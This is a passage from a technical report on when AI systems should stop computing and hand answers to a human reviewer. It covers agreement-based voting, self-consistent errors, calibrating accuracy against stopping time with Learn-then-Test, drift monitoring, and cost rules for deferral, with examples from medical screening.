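A rule could be designed for correctness if it had some other information about which answers are right. In *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025), each sample comes with a confidence C. With K possible answers, a sample multiplies the score of the answer it gives by C and the score of every other answer by (1 − C)/(K − 1). Suppose there are two possible answers, and four samples say A with confidence 0.6 while two say B with confidence 0.9. When the scores are scaled to add up to 1, B has 0.94 and wins, although A has twice as many votes. If the confidences are exact probabilities of being right and some further assumptions hold, an answer accepted at a score of 0.94 is wrong at most 6 percent of the time.

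The method reduced the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7 while accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of ordinary voting. But there is little sign that using confidence in the vote improves accuracy. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than ordinary voting. In the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, final answers with a higher probability were more likely to be wrong.

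### How often wrong answers agree

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. For each science or trivia question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors on which their samples disagreed, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, checking for agreement may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

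Ding found many wrong answers with high agreement on harder questions. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. On 28 percent of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though the participants had written their own prompts.

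Some of this agreement probably reflects the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent, though the sample was only 48 questions. A few questions may also have faulty answer keys. GPT-4.1 is an old model without reasoning training, so the 48 percent figure may not apply to current systems.

Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and measured the chance that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem match. If four of six wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15, this chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. Reasoning raised the chance of a match in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the larger model, it rose from 0.096 to 0.193 on AIME problems and from 0.609 to 0.744 on the graduate-level science questions.

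Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two conditions produced errors on different problems. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors in both conditions. Wrong answers still matched each other more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough data. But this mattered on fewer problems, because the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent. An operator who switches reasoning on should expect fewer errors, but a larger share of them may pass a stopping rule quickly.

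Asking a different model would catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Ding found more overlap on the multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. Four-option questions leave less room for wrong answers to differ, which may explain part of the gap.

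### Agreement as a ranking signal

Despite these errors, agreement ranks answers well on many benchmarks. The table gives Althoubi's AUROC values for agreement among eight samples.

| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.918 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.952 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 0.939 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 0.956 | 0.893 |

On MATH-500, all four values are above the average of about 0.87 for trace length. In both models, agreement ranked answers slightly less well with reasoning on, as expected if wrong answers match each other more often. The difference disappears when reasoning models are compared with other models instead of with the same models with reasoning off.

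These figures are for a fixed number of samples. None of these studies reports an AUROC for the number of samples an adaptive rule takes. But when the rule stops on the tally alone, sample count and level of agreement should rank answers similarly, as the 4-to-0, 6-to-1 and 8-to-2 tallies illustrate.

The sample count ranks answers well by reliability, except for self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. For one Llama model on science questions, it separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent errors with only 0.46. A value near or below 0.5 is almost inevitable because the researchers selected these errors for their perfect agreement. A classifier that read the model's internal state reached 0.79, and adding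 a second model's internal state raised this to 0.87. An operator with access to these internals can therefore detect some errors that the sample count misses.

Ding's results are also much weaker than they look in the table. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote (1 for a perfect relation, 0 for none) ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was lowest for the full GPT-4.1 on the science questions, where most answers had high agreement whether they were right or wrong. An adaptive rule would stop early on nearly all of these questions, so the sample count could hardly rank them by reliability.

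The same difficulty arises when a strong model answers easy questions. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026), a recent DeepSeek model answered 60 arithmetic word problems and got four wrong. Three further samples per problem all agreed with the original answer on all but two problems. The original answers to those two were wrong, so disagreement was a good reason for review. The other two wrong answers had full agreement, so a reviewer relying on sample count would have had no reason to pick them over the 56 right ones.

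### Agents and abstention

Before each action in a task, some agents sample several proposals to see whether the proposals agree. Sethi distinguishes three claims about this agreement: it ranks outcomes, it helps decide which results to withhold, and acting on it improves the results.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model performed 30 tasks that involved moving through a text-based simulated house and handling objects. Three methods scored agreement, either among repeated samples or among answers to reworded prompts. These scores separated successful from failed tasks with AUROC values of 0.91 to 0.99. But each method succeeded on the same 11 tasks as the plain agent, despite making 2.5 to 4.6 times as many model calls.

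Withholding doubtful answers worked better, at least on single questions. On 236 arithmetic word problems with four samples each, 83.5 percent of the answers were right. Among the 142 answers with the highest agreement, about 97 percent were right. By these figures, the other 94 answers contained about 35 of the 39 errors, so having a reviewer check that 40 percent of the answers would have caught most of the mistakes. Sethi calculated this after the fact and did not test a fixed cut-off on new cases.

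Sethi also cites Mehta's work on agents that take many steps, where variation between runs could be used to decide which results to withhold, but voting added at most 2 percentage points of accuracy. An agent commits to its early mistakes, and later votes can't undo them. The timing of a review therefore matters, because a person who sees the disagreement before the agent acts can still prevent the error.

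## Can a stopping time be calibrated from past cases?

A stopping time can be calibrated from past cases if the operator has enough of them with known answers and neither the system nor its inputs have changed since. A few hundred cases give a rough curve of accuracy against stopping time. Statistical methods can also choose the stopping threshold with a guarantee on errors, but most of these guarantees limit only the errors that early stopping adds, not the total.

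### Estimating the curve by counting

To estimate a(t), the operator draws a random sample of past cases, has someone determine the right answer to each, and groups the cases by stopping time. The estimate for each group is the share of its cases that the AI answered correctly. Cases that stopped only because they reached a deadline or a token cap need a separate group, since they never met the threshold.

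These shares are uncertain. If 5 of 100 answers in a group are wrong, the 95 percent interval for the true error rate runs from roughly 2 to 11 percent. Even if a group has no errors, its true error rate may be above zero. If that rate is e, the probability that all n answers are right is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when e is close to 3/n. The upper limit is therefore about 3 percent after 100 error-free cases and about 14 percent after 20.

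The table shows invented results for 250 labeled reports from a news classifier.

| Sentences read | Reports | Right | Share right | 95% interval | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.95 |
| 6–10 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.76–0.91 | 0.86 |
| 11–20 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.86 |
| 21 or more | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.39–0.78 | 0.60 |

The last column comes from *isotonic regression*, which fits the data with the closest curve that never rises. When a later group did better than the previous one, the method merges the two and gives both their combined share, here 112 out of 130. The rise from 0.85 to 0.88 is small compared with the intervals, so it is probably noise. But the operator should smooth this way only if the original curve falls fairly steadily. In a system like MSDNet, which makes most of its errors at early exits, the method would flatten a real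 rise.

The interval is widest for the latest group, the group the operator most wants to know about. Labeling extra late cases would narrow it. Late cases can be overrepresented in the sample as long as cases are chosen at random within each group, because a(t) describes only the cases that stopped at t. With 100 late reports instead of 20 and the same share correct, the interval would shrink to 0.50–0.69.

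### Choosing a threshold with Learn-then-Test

The curve describes a stopping rule already in use. An operator who still has to choose the threshold might try many values on the labeled cases and keep the one that stops earliest with an acceptable error rate. That threshold may have met the error limit on those cases only by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that accounts for this.

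The method treats every candidate threshold λ as unsafe until the data show otherwise. "Unsafe" means that R(λ), the true rate of whatever error the operator wants to limit, is above a tolerance α. If the threshold produces k errors in n labeled cases, we can calculate how likely so few errors would be at an error rate of exactly α:

p = P( Binomial(n, α) ≤ k ).

A small p-value is evidence that the true rate is below α. Suppose the operator has 100 labeled cases, tolerates an error rate of 10 percent, and requires a p-value of at most 0.05.

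| Threshold | Errors in 100 cases | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.00003 | certified |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.002 | certified |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0.024 | certified |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0.117 | fails, testing ends |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.024 | never tested |

The operator tests the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first failure. The order must not depend on the labeled cases. Here the lowest certified threshold is 0.90. The value 0.80 would have passed by itself, but it comes after a failure, so it isn't certified. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with a probability of at most 5 percent, however long the list is. Without a fixed order, the operator could divide the 5 percent among all the candidates, but each test would then be much harder to pass.

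The guarantee is that, with at least 95 percent probability over the draw of the labeled cases, the chosen threshold has a true error rate of at most 10 percent. The error rate is an average over all future cases, which have to come from the same source as the labeled ones.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, used the method to decide when reasoning models should stop thinking. With a 5 percent tolerance, even a perfect record needs at least 59 labeled questions to pass, so they could not certify any early stopping with 25 or 50. Their certified rules saved an average of 22.7 percent of the tokens with the binomial test, but only 0.9 percent with a cruder test based on Hoeffding's inequality.

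### Guarantees tied to the stopping time

Ringel and colleagues were the first to give such guarantees to classifiers that read their input step by step. They limit the *accuracy gap*, the share of cases that the classifier would get right with the full input but gets wrong because it stopped early:

accuracy gap = P(full answer right and early answer wrong).

In the main experiment, a language model with 13 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions about long documents, which it read in ten parts. The experiment used 3,073 questions for calibration and 1,536 for testing, and was repeated with 100 random divisions of the questions. The tolerance was 10 percent, at a confidence level of 99 percent.

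They first used Learn-then-Test to choose one threshold for all ten steps. This produced the rule described earlier, which met its target overall but often missed it among the earliest stops. This can happen because the overall gap is an average, so small gaps at late stops offset large gaps at early ones. If 400 early stops have a gap of 20 percent and 600 late stops have a gap of 2 percent, the overall gap is 9.2 percent.

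Their main contribution is a stronger guarantee, which holds for every step t at once:

P(full answer right and early answer wrong | τ ≤ t) ≤ α.

The condition covers all the cases that have stopped by step t, so a rule can no longer offset bad early stops with good late ones. The method sets a separate threshold for each step, in two stages. The first stage uses one part of the calibration data and goes through the steps in order, giving each the lowest threshold that keeps the observed gap among all stops so far within the tolerance. These thresholds are only candidates because they may fit that data too closely.

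The second stage tests them on the rest of the data, starting with a rule that can stop only at the last step, then one that can stop at either of the last two steps, and so on. Each version has to pass the binomial test for every t at which it can stop, and the procedure keeps the last version that passes. The earliest steps often have few cases, so testing them last means that a failure there doesn't prevent the rule from stopping at later steps.

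On the reading task, the new rule kept the gap below 10 percent at every step, but the model read 83 percent of the document on average, compared with 48 percent under the single threshold.

The stronger guarantee does not always delay stopping. On the Crop dataset, which has 46 time steps, the single threshold had a gap of 8.6 percent overall but 17.1 percent among the earliest fifth of stops. The new method reduced the gap among the earliest stops to 5.7 percent and stopped sooner, after 45 percent of the steps instead of 58 percent. Ringel and colleagues attribute this to its separate thresholds, which provide more possible rules to choose from.

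### Why not a guarantee for each step?

A guarantee for all cases stopped by time t can hold even when the cases that stop late have a large gap. Suppose 900 cases stop by step 3 with a gap of 4 percent, and 100 more stop at step 4 with a gap of 60 percent. The gap among all 1,000 is 9.6 percent, which is within the tolerance. An operator who wants to know how far to trust answers from step 4 needs a guarantee for that step alone.

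Ringel and colleagues call such a guarantee infeasible without unrealistic assumptions, at least for a rule that does any useful early stopping. The difficulty is that some stopping times are rare. If one case in 10,000 stops at step 412, a calibration set of 1,000 cases will probably contain no such case. We can't infer the accuracy at step 412 from other steps unless we assume that accuracy changes smoothly from one step to the next. A method that has to work for every possible source of data can't assume this, so it would have to forbid stopping at step 412.

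The problem is much smaller when there are only a few groups and all are common, such as the four loops of a looped network or the four bins in the table. Once the stopping rule is fixed, the labeled cases in a group are a random sample of that group, so the binomial calculation applies to each. To have 95 percent confidence in all four limits together, the operator can allow each a 1.25 percent chance of being wrong. A group then needs 86 error-free cases, instead of 59, to show that its error rate is below 5 percent.

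These limits apply to the average of each group, so in the group "21 or more", answers given after 90 sentences could be much worse than those given after 22. The operator also needs different labeled cases for setting the threshold and for estimating the curve. Otherwise, a threshold that happened to perform well on those cases will make the estimates too optimistic.

Having too few cases is also a problem for the guarantee by time t. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), which builds on Ringel and colleagues' method, notes that small samples make the limits so cautious that the system can't stop early. To address this, it adds unlabeled cases to the labeled ones.

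### A small accuracy gap with many errors

The accuracy gap compares early answers with full computation, whereas a reviewer cares about whether an answer is right. The two are related as follows:

early error rate = full error rate + accuracy gap − share that only the early answer gets right.

A guarantee on the gap limits only the middle term, and the first term can still be large. Dong and colleagues, who call the same quantity "lost-correct risk", certified token budgets and learned stopping rules for four reasoning models. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on graduate-level science questions, the certified token budget lost the correct answer on only 1.8 percent of questions, within the 5 percent tolerance. But about 40 percent of the answers were wrong, because the model was wrong on 38 percent even with full reasoning.

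A rule designed to keep the gap small may also produce errors among the early answers, which a reviewer who checks only late answers would miss. Dong and colleagues trained their rule to predict whether stopping is "safe", which includes every case in which full reasoning would also be wrong. Like Kubaty and colleagues' add-on for image classifiers, such a rule can save computation by stopping early on hopeless questions, and the certificate doesn't count the errors on those questions.

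Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, trained simple classifiers on a reasoning model's internal states to predict whether its current answer matched the one it would give with its full token budget. They set the stopping threshold with Learn-then-Test. As with LEV's stopping rule, this target needs no answer key. They also chose it because a model may never get some questions right. The method cut reasoning tokens by up to 60 percent on questions like those used for calibration, but by at most 20 percent on other datasets.

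Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, come closer to what a reviewer needs because they count confident answers that are wrong. Their rule stops reasoning when confidence is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, which rises as the model uses more tokens. In one test, they set the thresholds for an 8-billion-parameter model using only 50 AIME problems. When they relied on the observed error rate for those problems, the error rate on new problems often exceeded the target. Correcting for the small sample kept it below the target.

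Even this measure divides by all questions, so it is not the error rate among confident answers. If 10 of 100 questions stop at the upper threshold and 5 of those answers are wrong, the rule meets a 5 percent target, although half of its confident answers are wrong. To estimate a(t), the operator has to divide by the number of cases that stopped in the same way.

The lower threshold could be useful for deferral. In tests that mixed mathematics and science questions, reasoning mostly stopped at the lower threshold on questions the model could not solve even with its full budget, and at the upper threshold on those it could. Two traces of equal length can therefore deserve very different levels of trust, so an operator should record which threshold ended the reasoning as well as when it ended.

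### What makes the curve go out of date

A curve can become wrong even if nobody changes the system. In the mixed-coin example, half the coins had a bias of 0.6 and half were hard coins with a bias of 0.52, and answers after 6 tosses were right 80 percent of the time. If the share of hard coins rises from 50 to 80 percent, this accuracy falls to 70 percent under the same stopping rule, because more of the early stops come from hard coins that happened to produce a quick lead. A similar drop occurred in a real system, where LEV's one-loop answers were much less accurate on questions from new sources.

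Dong and colleagues measured how badly certified rules can fail on new inputs. They certified each rule on one benchmark, with a 5 percent tolerance for lost questions, then applied it to another benchmark with the same model. The fixed token budgets exceeded the tolerance in 18 of 44 transfers, and so did the learned rules, even though these respond to each question. The worst loss was 50.8 percent.

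Most failures happened when the rule moved from questions with short reasoning to questions with long reasoning. The token budgets exceeded the tolerance in 17 of 22 moves in this direction, but in only 1 of 22 in the opposite direction, where the rules were too cautious and saved less. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the average loss below 5 percent in every case. Most changes in everyday traffic are smaller than a move between benchmarks, so the failures an operator sees should be smaller too.

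Changes to the system can invalidate the curve too:

- A lower stopping threshold makes answers come sooner and on weaker evidence, so a(t) changes at every step.
- A new token limit changes which cases are cut off and how long the longest traces are.
- Training for shorter answers, such as Yi and colleagues', shifts the whole time scale.
- A model update can change the stopping times, the accuracy and the relation between them all at once.

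After a change to the system, the old labeled inputs are still useful because their right answers are the same. The operator can run the new version on those inputs and estimate a new curve without new labels. If the inputs themselves have changed, somebody has to label new cases.

Althoubi tested the effect of skipping this step by carrying a confidence score over from one family of models to another. The score combined six signals, including trace length and agreement among samples. When Althoubi fitted it on Google's Gemma-3 models and applied it to the Olmo-3 models, its calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself. Transfer affected the ranking much less. In five of six transfers between families, the AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864, close to the 0.819 to 0.870 for scores used on the family they were fitted on.

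An operator who switches models could therefore probably keep sending the 20 lowest-ranked answers to the reviewer for now. But the old probabilities and fixed cut-offs, such as "review everything over 8,000 tokens", no longer apply.

Some researchers try to do without a fixed calibration set. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) argues that thresholds rarely transfer between models and datasets and that calibrating for every combination is often impractical, so it proposes a stopping rule based on accumulated evidence. Bajpai and Hanawal keep adjusting the exit threshold as inputs arrive, for a similar reason. These adjustments may help the system, but they complicate the operator's task because each one can change a(t). The operator would have to record the threshold used for each case and group the cases by threshold as well as by time.

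### Monitoring the curve with audits

The easiest check is to monitor stopping times, which requires no labels. If the share of reports that take more than 20 sentences doubles within a week, something has changed, and the operator should check whether the curve still holds. Steady stopping times don't prove that it does, because errors can increase among quick, confident answers.

Each review of a deferred case also produces a label. If the reviewer handles the 18 slowest reports each day, the late end of the curve gains 90 labeled cases in a five-day week. These cases don't show how accurate the early answers are, and early answers make up most of the output. The operator therefore needs to have a random sample of the answers that the system would not defer reviewed as well. At two of these random reviews a day, it takes 50 working days to collect 100 cases.

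The random reviews also let the operator estimate the total number of errors. If the reviewer checks one in 20 of the answers that were not deferred, each error found represents about 20 among all the answers that were not deferred. Adding up the errors from both kinds of review without this weighting would give a misleading error rate, because slow answers are heavily overrepresented among the reviewed answers.

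Monitoring the accuracy gap is harder than monitoring a(t), which requires only the right answers. Dong and colleagues point out that an operator can't measure the gap from the answers a service delivers, because a system that stops early never produces the answer it would have given with full reasoning. The operator has to know the right answers and also let the model finish reasoning on a sample of questions.

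An operator who checks the audit results every day will sooner or later see an alarming week by chance. A likelihood ratio of the kind Wald used avoids this problem. Suppose the curve shows a 5 percent error rate for early answers, and the operator wants to know if it has risen to 20 percent. The ratio starts at 1. Each audited error multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The operator recalibrates if the ratio reaches 20.

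If the true error rate is at most 5 percent, the expected factor is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. If the rate has risen to 20 percent, the alarm comes after about 25 audited answers on average, which takes two and a half working weeks at two audits a day. A long run of right answers before the change pushes the ratio far below 1 and delays the alarm. The operator can avoid this by restarting the test every month or so, but each restart carries its own false-alarm risk of up to 5 percent.

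## When should a late answer go to a human reviewer?

A late answer should go to a reviewer if the reviewer is more likely than the system to be right, by a margin large enough to justify the review. An operator who has the curve a(t) can calculate this. But the savings may be small even if the curve is perfect, because many wrong answers come early and many late answers are right.

### The cost rule

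Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition program should refuse to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow assigned one penalty to errors and another to refusals, and that the program should refuse whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for refusing.

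A case that goes to a person still gets an answer, and that answer may be wrong too. Write C for the cost of an error, c for the cost of a review, and h(t) for the reviewer's accuracy on cases that stopped at step t. The operator should defer when

C × (1 − a(t)) > c + C × (1 − h(t)),

which is the same as

h(t) − a(t) > c / C.

Suppose an error costs 10, a review costs 2, and the reviewer is right 95 percent of the time at every t. Deferring a case costs 2 for the review plus 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the reviewer's mistakes, or 2.5 in total. Accepting the system's answer costs 10 × (1 − a(t)) on average. The operator should therefore defer when a(t) is below 0.75.

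The decision depends only on whether the accuracy is above or below 0.75. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule, where a program that should answer whenever its probability is above 0.8 will answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An operator with few labeled cases should therefore use them for the stopping times where a(t) is close to the cut-off.

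*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when the probabilities are only estimates. But small errors near the cut-off do little harm. If the true accuracy is 0.74 and the operator accepts the answer, the expected cost is 2.6 instead of 2.5. An outdated curve can do more damage. If the curve gives 0.80 for answers whose accuracy is now only 0.60, the expected cost of accepting one is 4.0.

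The reviewer's accuracy may also depend on whether the system was right, especially if the reviewer sees its answer. Sethi gives a version of the rule that allows for this. Let e be the chance that the system is wrong, r the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Review is worthwhile when

e × r − (1 − e) × d > c / C.

With r = 0.95 and d = 0.05, this gives the same cut-off as before. If the reviewer instead approves most of what appears on the screen, so that r is only 0.6 and d is 0.02, review is worthwhile only when the system's accuracy is below about 65 percent.

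### Coins of two difficulties

In the earlier mixture of easy and hard coins, the test stops when one side leads by 6. The curve a(t) falls below 0.75 after step 42, so under the rule the operator should defer every later answer.

About 21 percent of the coins run past step 42. The system is right about 72 percent of these, compared with 78 percent of the others. They account for only about 26 percent of the errors, and deferring them lowers the cost per case by 3 percent, from 2.31 to 2.25.

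Better calibration would not help here, because the curve is already exactly right. The problem is that stopping times for easy and hard coins overlap. Only 28 percent of the hard coins run past step 42, along with 14 percent of the easy ones. The reviewer therefore never sees most of the hard coins, and a third of the coins sent for review are easy.

The table compares this policy with some others.

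| Which cases the operator defers | Share deferred | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.31 |
| A random selection | 21% | 2.35 |
| Those that stop after step 42 | 21% | 2.25 |
| All hard coins, if their difficulty is known | 50% | 1.65 |
| Those on which a second run gives a different answer | 31% | 1.54 |
| All | 100% | 2.50 |

Knowing each coin's difficulty would save about ten times as much as knowing its stopping time. An operator might learn the difficulty from the case itself, for instance if reports from one news agency are always harder to classify.

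Deferring based on a second run works even better. The operator tosses the same coin again until one side leads by 6, and defers the case if the two answers differ. The first answer is right 89 percent of the time when the two agree, but only 50 percent of the time when they differ, because each is then equally likely to be right. A second run can also reveal that an easy coin had an unlucky first run, which the coin's difficulty can't. It takes about 30 more tosses per case, which the table doesn't account for.

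The table omits terminal confidence because every run ends with the same lead, so it can't separate the cases. In most AI systems, terminal confidence does vary, which makes it an alternative to stopping time for deciding which answers go to a reviewer.

### Deferring the longest reasoning traces

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) directly tested deferral based on stopping time. They gave three reasoning models 500 of the hardest problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and passed the problems with the longest reasoning traces to a hypothetical expert. They assumed this expert would answer instantly and always be right.

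Qwen3-235B got 2.8 percent of the problems wrong. Deferring the longest 7.5 percent of its traces cut its error rate on the rest to about 1 percent. DeepSeek R1 had to defer 20 percent to cut its error rate from 5.8 to 3 percent. The error rate of OpenAI's o3 did not improve. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's optimization of the reasoning process has weakened the link between length and error.

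On these figures, reviewing Qwen3's deferred answers would have roughly broken even. The policy deferred 7.5 percent of the problems, or about 38. The model made 14 errors in total and about 5 on the problems it kept, so about 9 of the 38 deferred answers were wrong. That is roughly one in four, the break-even rate with the costs used above. With a perfect reviewer, the break-even rate would be one in five, and the reviews would save slightly more than they cost.

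For R1, the first 38 reviews would catch about 11 errors. Extending deferral to 20 percent of the problems adds about 62 reviews but catches only about 6 more errors. The full 100 reviews still lower the error rate, but the last 62 cost more than they save. An operator should judge a cut-off by the accuracy of the cases just beyond it rather than the average over all deferred cases, which includes the longest and least reliable traces.

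### Does time add anything to confidence?

Terminal confidence can help choose which answers to defer even when the reviewer is another model. Song and colleagues compared two models that choose among fixed options, Kev-0.8B and the larger Kev-4B, on 231 questions. Exactly one of the two was right on only 42 of them. Sending Kev-4B the half of the questions on which Kev-0.8B was least confident gave nearly the same accuracy as using Kev-4B for all of them. But choosing questions by confidence was better than choosing them at random only when more than a seventh of the questions were sent to Kev-4B. Perhaps the questions with the lowest confidence were often too hard for both models.

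It is less clear whether time improves such decisions. The best evidence is about ranking. Devic and colleagues found that adding trace length to stated confidence usually raised the AUROC, but AUROC doesn't measure how much an operator would save. Suppose that among answers with a stated confidence of about 0.85, the fast ones are right 90 percent of the time and the slow ones 80 percent. Time improves the ranking, but the operator still accepts all the answers because both groups are above the cut-off of 0.75. If the slow ones were right only 65 percent of the time, the operator would send them for review instead, and each review would save 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.

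How much an operator would save by considering stopping time depends on how much the system's final probability already accounts for it. To find out, the operator can group labeled cases by both confidence and time, apply the cost rule to each group, and compare the total cost with that of using confidence alone.

Signals that rank answers well may also change few decisions. In Althoubi's tests of confidence-weighted voting, the weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5 percent of cases. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time. A combination of six signals, including length and agreement, brought no gain on new benchmarks. These results are about which answer to return, so they don't show whether the same signals would pick good cases for review.

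Agreement among a language model's samples plays the same role as the second run in the coin example, but it is usually weaker evidence. The model may repeat the same error in every sample, whereas a second run uses new tosses.

A trial of any such signal also needs enough errors. In one of Sethi's comparisons, a statistical test needed at least six changed outcomes to detect an improvement, but the system had made only four errors, so even a method that corrected all four would have failed the test. An operator whose system is right 98 percent of the time can expect only two errors in a pilot of 100 cases, too few to show whether sorting by time works.

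### Cases still undecided at a deadline

So far the operator has only had to decide whether to accept a finished answer. The decision is different while the system is still running. The curve a(t) describes cases that stopped at step t, so it doesn't apply to a case still running after that step. The table gives the accuracy for the mixed coins in each situation.

| Situation | Step 20 | Step 42 |
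|---|---|---|
| The test stops at this step | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| It is undecided and can run until it stops | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| It is undecided and has to answer now | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The last row matters if the deadline is fixed. An immediate answer at step 42 is wrong 41 percent of the time, with an average loss of 4.1. Handing the case to a human reviewer has a loss of 2.5, so the operator should do that instead.

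With no fixed deadline, the operator has to compare handing the case to a reviewer with letting the system continue. An answer that arrives at step 20 is reliable enough to accept. A case still undecided at that step has an expected accuracy of 0.748 if it runs to the end, which is just below the cut-off, so the reviewer would be slightly better than the system if the operator had to make a final choice then.

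Usually, though, the operator can wait and call the reviewer later. Of the coins still undecided after step 20, 61 percent stop by step 42 with answers worth accepting, and the operator can then send the rest to the reviewer. This lowers the expected cost from 2.50 to 2.39, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than 0.11 per case.

After step 42, the operator may as well end the test and hand over the case, because every later answer would go to the reviewer anyway. Waiting longer could make sense if a(t) rose again later, as it does in systems whose slow answers are the most reliable.

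For AI systems, it is harder to predict how accurate an answer would be after more computation, because confidence may be a poor guide to which errors the extra computation would correct, as in Song and colleagues' looped models. An operator can estimate the average benefit of continuing by letting a random sample of undecided cases continue and checking their answers.

A system can also hand a case to a person before the slow model starts. Zellinger and Thomson put a faster model without reasoning training in front of the reasoning model. Depending on its confidence, the fast model answers the question, passes it to the reasoning model, or sends it straight to a person. When the fast model handled 60 percent of the questions, the system with R1 responded 36.5 percent sooner. Its accuracy on the questions it didn't send to a person, averaged over deferral rates from 0 to 20 percent, fell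 from 96 to 91 percent. The system saved less time than expected because most of the questions that still reached R1 needed long traces.

### Learning when the reviewer is better

The cost rule requires the reviewer's accuracy as well as the system's, and both can vary from case to case. Methods that estimate the two together are called *learning to defer*. A prominent example is CoDoC, a system for medical images presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023).

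CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' recorded opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. It estimates how well the AI and the clinicians do at each score, and defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. Because cancers are rare, some scores have few past cases, and many different cut-offs can look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighboring scores, much as an operator might smooth a(t).

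Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists normally read each case and a third may settle disagreements. The table shows sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of cancer-free women cleared).

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Radiologists, with double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
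| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC also needed about 1.4 fewer human readings per case than double reading. It did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone because the two made different mistakes. In a second test, on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it helped with three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score would have improved results significantly.

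An operator could use the same method with stopping time in place of the confidence score, by recording the system's accuracy and the reviewers' accuracy in each time group. The reviewers would also have to check some cases the system answered early, or the operator could not compare the two accuracies on those cases.

### Trials in breast cancer screening

CoDoC was tested on cases that radiologists had already decided, so its results did not affect any patient's care. In later studies, AI has allocated radiologists' work in actual screening, using estimated risk or confidence instead of running time.

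In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, the AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*). The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, after a negative result, was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading (ICT&Health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*). The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so the trial doesn't show how much of the difference came from how it assigned radiologists.

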